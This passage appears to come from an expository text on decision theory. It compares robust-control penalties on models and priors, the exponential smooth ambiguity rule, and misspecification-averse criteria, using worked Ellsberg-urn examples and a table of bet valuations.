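An opponent who can change both the models and the prior chooses a joint distribution of model and outcome. Let π_θ be the distribution of outcomes under model θ, and p_θ his replacement for it. He also replaces μ with Q. For a model θ and an outcome w, the logarithm of the ratio between his probability and hers is

log [Q(θ)p_θ(w) / (μ(θ)π_θ(w))] = log [Q(θ)/μ(θ)] + log [p_θ(w)/π_θ(w)]

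Averaging both sides under his probabilities gives

KL(joint) = KL(Q‖μ) + ∫ KL(p_θ‖π_θ) dQ

This is the *chain rule* for relative entropy. The last term averages the changes within models under the opponent's prior, not the original one. Under the exponential smooth rule, the opponent can make only the changes measured by the first term, as if any change to a model carried an infinite penalty.

Now suppose he pays the same price κ for both parts. The chain rule also works in the opposite order, with the outcome first and the model second:

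KL(joint) = KL(p̄‖π̄) + average of KL(his posterior‖her posterior)

Here π̄ is the predictive distribution and p̄ is his version of it. The posteriors are the probabilities of the models after the outcome is known, and the average is over outcomes. Her payoff depends only on the outcome, so he gains nothing by distorting the posteriors and leaves them alone. What remains is

min over p̄ of { E_p̄[u] + κ KL(p̄‖π̄) }

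which is the multiplier rule applied to the predictive distribution, the merger that Hansen and Sargent pointed out for equal prices.

For the bet on black with a price of 4, he lowers the prior probability of θ₁ to 0.39, the chance of black under θ₁ from 0.5 to 0.119, and the chance under θ₂ from 0.125 to 0.019. Most of the relative entropy comes from changing the models (0.174) rather than the prior (0.025). The total, 0.199, equals the relative entropy of his overall chance of black, 0.058, with respect to the original 5/16. Changing the prior alone could not lower the chance of black below 0.125.

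If the penalty parameters differ, with λ for the models and κ for the prior, the two adjustments stay separate. The last column of the table is for a bet on black from an urn that someone has told her is five-sixteenths black, a description she doubts with penalty parameter λ.

| Price for models, λ | Price for the prior, κ | Bet on black | Bet on red | Black, described urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
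| infinite | infinite | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| infinite | 4 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | infinite | 1.36 | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.26 |

The second row shows the exponential smooth rule. The value of the bet on red falls below 2 only when the opponent can change the models, and in that case the penalty for changing the prior doesn't affect that value.

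The last column shows that fear of misspecification does not replace ambiguity aversion. Someone who doubts her models but trusts her prior prefers the urn with unknown contents, at 1.36 against 1.26, the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern. A decision maker prefers the described urn only if κ is below λ, which means the opponent faces a smaller penalty for changing the prior than for changing the models.

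Hansen and Sargent find both kinds of robustness interesting and see little reason to combine them under one penalty. They offer two versions that adjust them separately. One has two penalty parameters, as in the table. The other penalises changes to the models but limits the prior to a fixed set around μ, such as an entropy ball. They also suggest varying the two parameters and looking at the resulting worst-case distributions to find out which doubts matter most for a decision. Hashidate gives a reason to expect the two parameters to differ. An investor who has her own forecast and an adviser's may fear that a forecast is wrong about the market, and separately fear that she has misjudged how much weight to give each one.

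### Models that predict one outcome for certain

Suppose instead that her models are "the ball will be black", "the ball will be red" and "the ball will be white", with prior probabilities 5/16, 1/4 and 7/16. Each model predicts a colour with certainty, and any departure from such a prediction has infinite relative entropy, so the opponent never changes a model and λ has no effect. But a prior over these models is a distribution over colours, so doubt about the prior is the same as doubt about a single predictive model. By reweighting the prior, the opponent can reach every distribution over colours, including one without red. The exponential smooth rule with κ = 4 now gives 1.26 for black and 0.97 for red, as in the equal-price row.

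The same happens for any φ. Each model's expected utility is now the utility of a known outcome, so the smooth rule averages φ(u), which is v, over outcomes. This is expected utility with v in place of u. The rule therefore gains protection against misspecification only by giving up the distinction between risk and ambiguity, which it was designed to make. She then cannot make Ellsberg's choices, because she holds one distribution over colours.

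This also explains a disagreement over what the axioms for multiplier preferences mean. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, and later Strzalecki, motivated the axioms with Hansen and Sargent's work on misspecified models. Hansen and Sargent now argue that if the "states" in the axioms are the parameters of statistical models, the axioms describe doubt about the prior. If each state instead fixes the outcome, the same formula describes doubt about a model of the outcomes. Anyone who applies the theorem therefore has to say what the states are.

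### Why not list more models?

An urn can be filled with eight balls of three colours in only 45 ways. A decision maker could list them all, give each a positive prior probability and let the opponent reweight them. The opponent could then choose an urn without red balls. This works well for an urn, provided that every ball is equally likely to be drawn.

Most problems have no such complete list. Hansen and Sargent point out that when distributions can vary in infinitely many dimensions, a prior over all of them has to leave most of them out. It must put all its probability on a *meager* set, which is small in a precise topological sense. Reweighting does not help, because the opponent's priors can give weight only to models that the original prior already includes. Hansen and Sargent therefore put no prior on the unlisted distributions. The opponent may use any of them, subject to a penalty,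 so the decision maker need not say in advance how her models might be wrong.

### Distance from the nearest model

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give this idea an axiomatic basis. The decision maker has a set of *structured models*, which she can support with theory or evidence, but she fears that none is correct. All other distributions are *unstructured*. She considers them too, and the penalty on each depends on its distance from the nearest structured model. With relative entropy as the distance, her rule is

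min over p of { E_p[u] + λ min over θ of KL(p‖π_θ) }

In the bet on black with λ = 4, an urn without black balls gives an expected utility of zero. The nearest model is θ₂, at a relative entropy of 0.134, so the penalty is 0.53 and the total is also 0.53. The minimum total is slightly lower, 0.46, and occurs when the chance of black is 0.019. The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, so she can also find 0.46 by worsening each model separately and taking the lower value. The rule has no prior and is Wald's worst case over the listed models, with what the authors call a "protective belt" of unstructured models around them.

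The even mixture of θ₁ and θ₂ is not on the list, so it carries a penalty of 0.39. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat such "hybrid models" as more than statistical devices, and one of their axioms gives mixtures a special role.

The axioms use two rankings of actions. The first contains only the comparisons the decision maker could defend to others. It ranks one action above another if the first does at least as well under each structured model, after allowing for errors in that model. This leaves many pairs uncompared, so she needs a second, complete ranking in order to choose. An axiom called *caution* says that she takes a sure action over an uncertain one unless she can defend the uncertain one. Caution produces the minimum over models. Without it, she can combine the models' values, lowered to allow for errors, in other ways, including a smooth average with a prior and a function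 φ. Formenti points out that this separates fear of misspecification from aversion to ambiguity among the listed models, which the cautious rule combines.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision maker *misspecification neutral*, or unafraid of misspecification, if she follows her structured models whenever they all agree. Under their cautious rule, she is neutral exactly when she uses plain maxmin over the listed models. So even Wald's rule, the limit of extreme ambiguity aversion, offers no protection against a list that omits the true model. Every smooth rule is also misspecification neutral, because a higher expected utility under every model always means a higher average. For example, the bet on red has a higher expected utility than a sure 1.5 under both models. The smooth decision maker therefore takes the bet, while the one with the protective belt values it at 0.97 and takes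 the sure 1.5.

Relative entropy has its own limitation. *Robust optimal investment and consumption strategies with portfolio constraints and stochastic environment* (2024) notes that it admits only alternatives that give zero probability to whatever the reference model rules out. If every listed model says that the urn has no green balls, a green ball is impossible under every alternative too. In continuous time the opponent can change a stock's drift but not its volatility, since a price path reveals the volatility exactly. Hashidate mentions distances based on how much probability must move between outcomes and how far. These can give a finite penalty to models that allow a green ball, but the decision maker must first say how far green is from the other colours.

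### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) adds further doubts to the same structure, starting from Berk's result about learning with wrong models. It separately represents the ambiguity the decision maker perceives, her attitude to it, and her fear of misspecification, which is captured by a parameter ε. With a suitable ε, she does not underestimate the true value of her risk statistic in the long run.

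In *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025), the opponent also distorts the controller's estimate of how much each state is worth to her. The standard continuous-time penalty, such as the deduction σ²/(2λ), measures how much she loses by guarding against nearby models. The added penalty can't be interpreted this way, because an error in her own valuation is not an alternative model of the world.

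Formenti applies the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues to games in which players learn from partial feedback. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player responds as well as possible to beliefs that her feedback does not contradict. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming when players only average over models, but a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies may not be when players fear misspecification. Such a player distrusts even a correct belief, so she may strictly prefer one of the actions she is supposed to mix.

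### Is the smooth rule still a form of robust control?

It is reasonable to call a worst case over priors robust, because a prior is also a probability model and can be wrong. In 2007, Hansen and Sargent introduced two penalties for a controller who cannot observe part of her system's state. One covers errors in the equations, given the hidden state, and the other covers errors in the distribution of the hidden state. If θ is the hidden state, the second penalty gives the exponential smooth rule, so Hansen and Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, included that rule in their own theory. The wider literature uses the word in the same way. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, calls the problem of choosing how much costly information to gather robust when the decision maker doubts only her prior over states.

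The label also fits better when the list of models is long. Bäuerle and Mahayni's theory allows a continuum of drifts, and a normal prior gives some weight to every drift. The opponent can then make the expected drift as low as he likes by moving the prior. He can do what the engineer's opponent does to the stock, but with a different relative entropy. If the prior standard deviation is 3 percentage points, moving the prior's mean down by 3 points has a relative entropy of 0.5, compared with only 0.2 for lowering the drift itself by 3 points over ten years.

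But the opponent who reweights drifts can still choose only among constant drifts. The engineer's opponent, who disturbs the equations, can make the drift depend on the date and on the investor's position, for example by lowering it only in the months when she holds the most stock. No prior over constant drifts reproduces that. As the investor observes more prices, the posterior narrows, and reweighting drifts changes their average less. With a fixed λ, the engineer's opponent can still take 2.25 points a year from an investor who holds only the stock, however long she has watched it.
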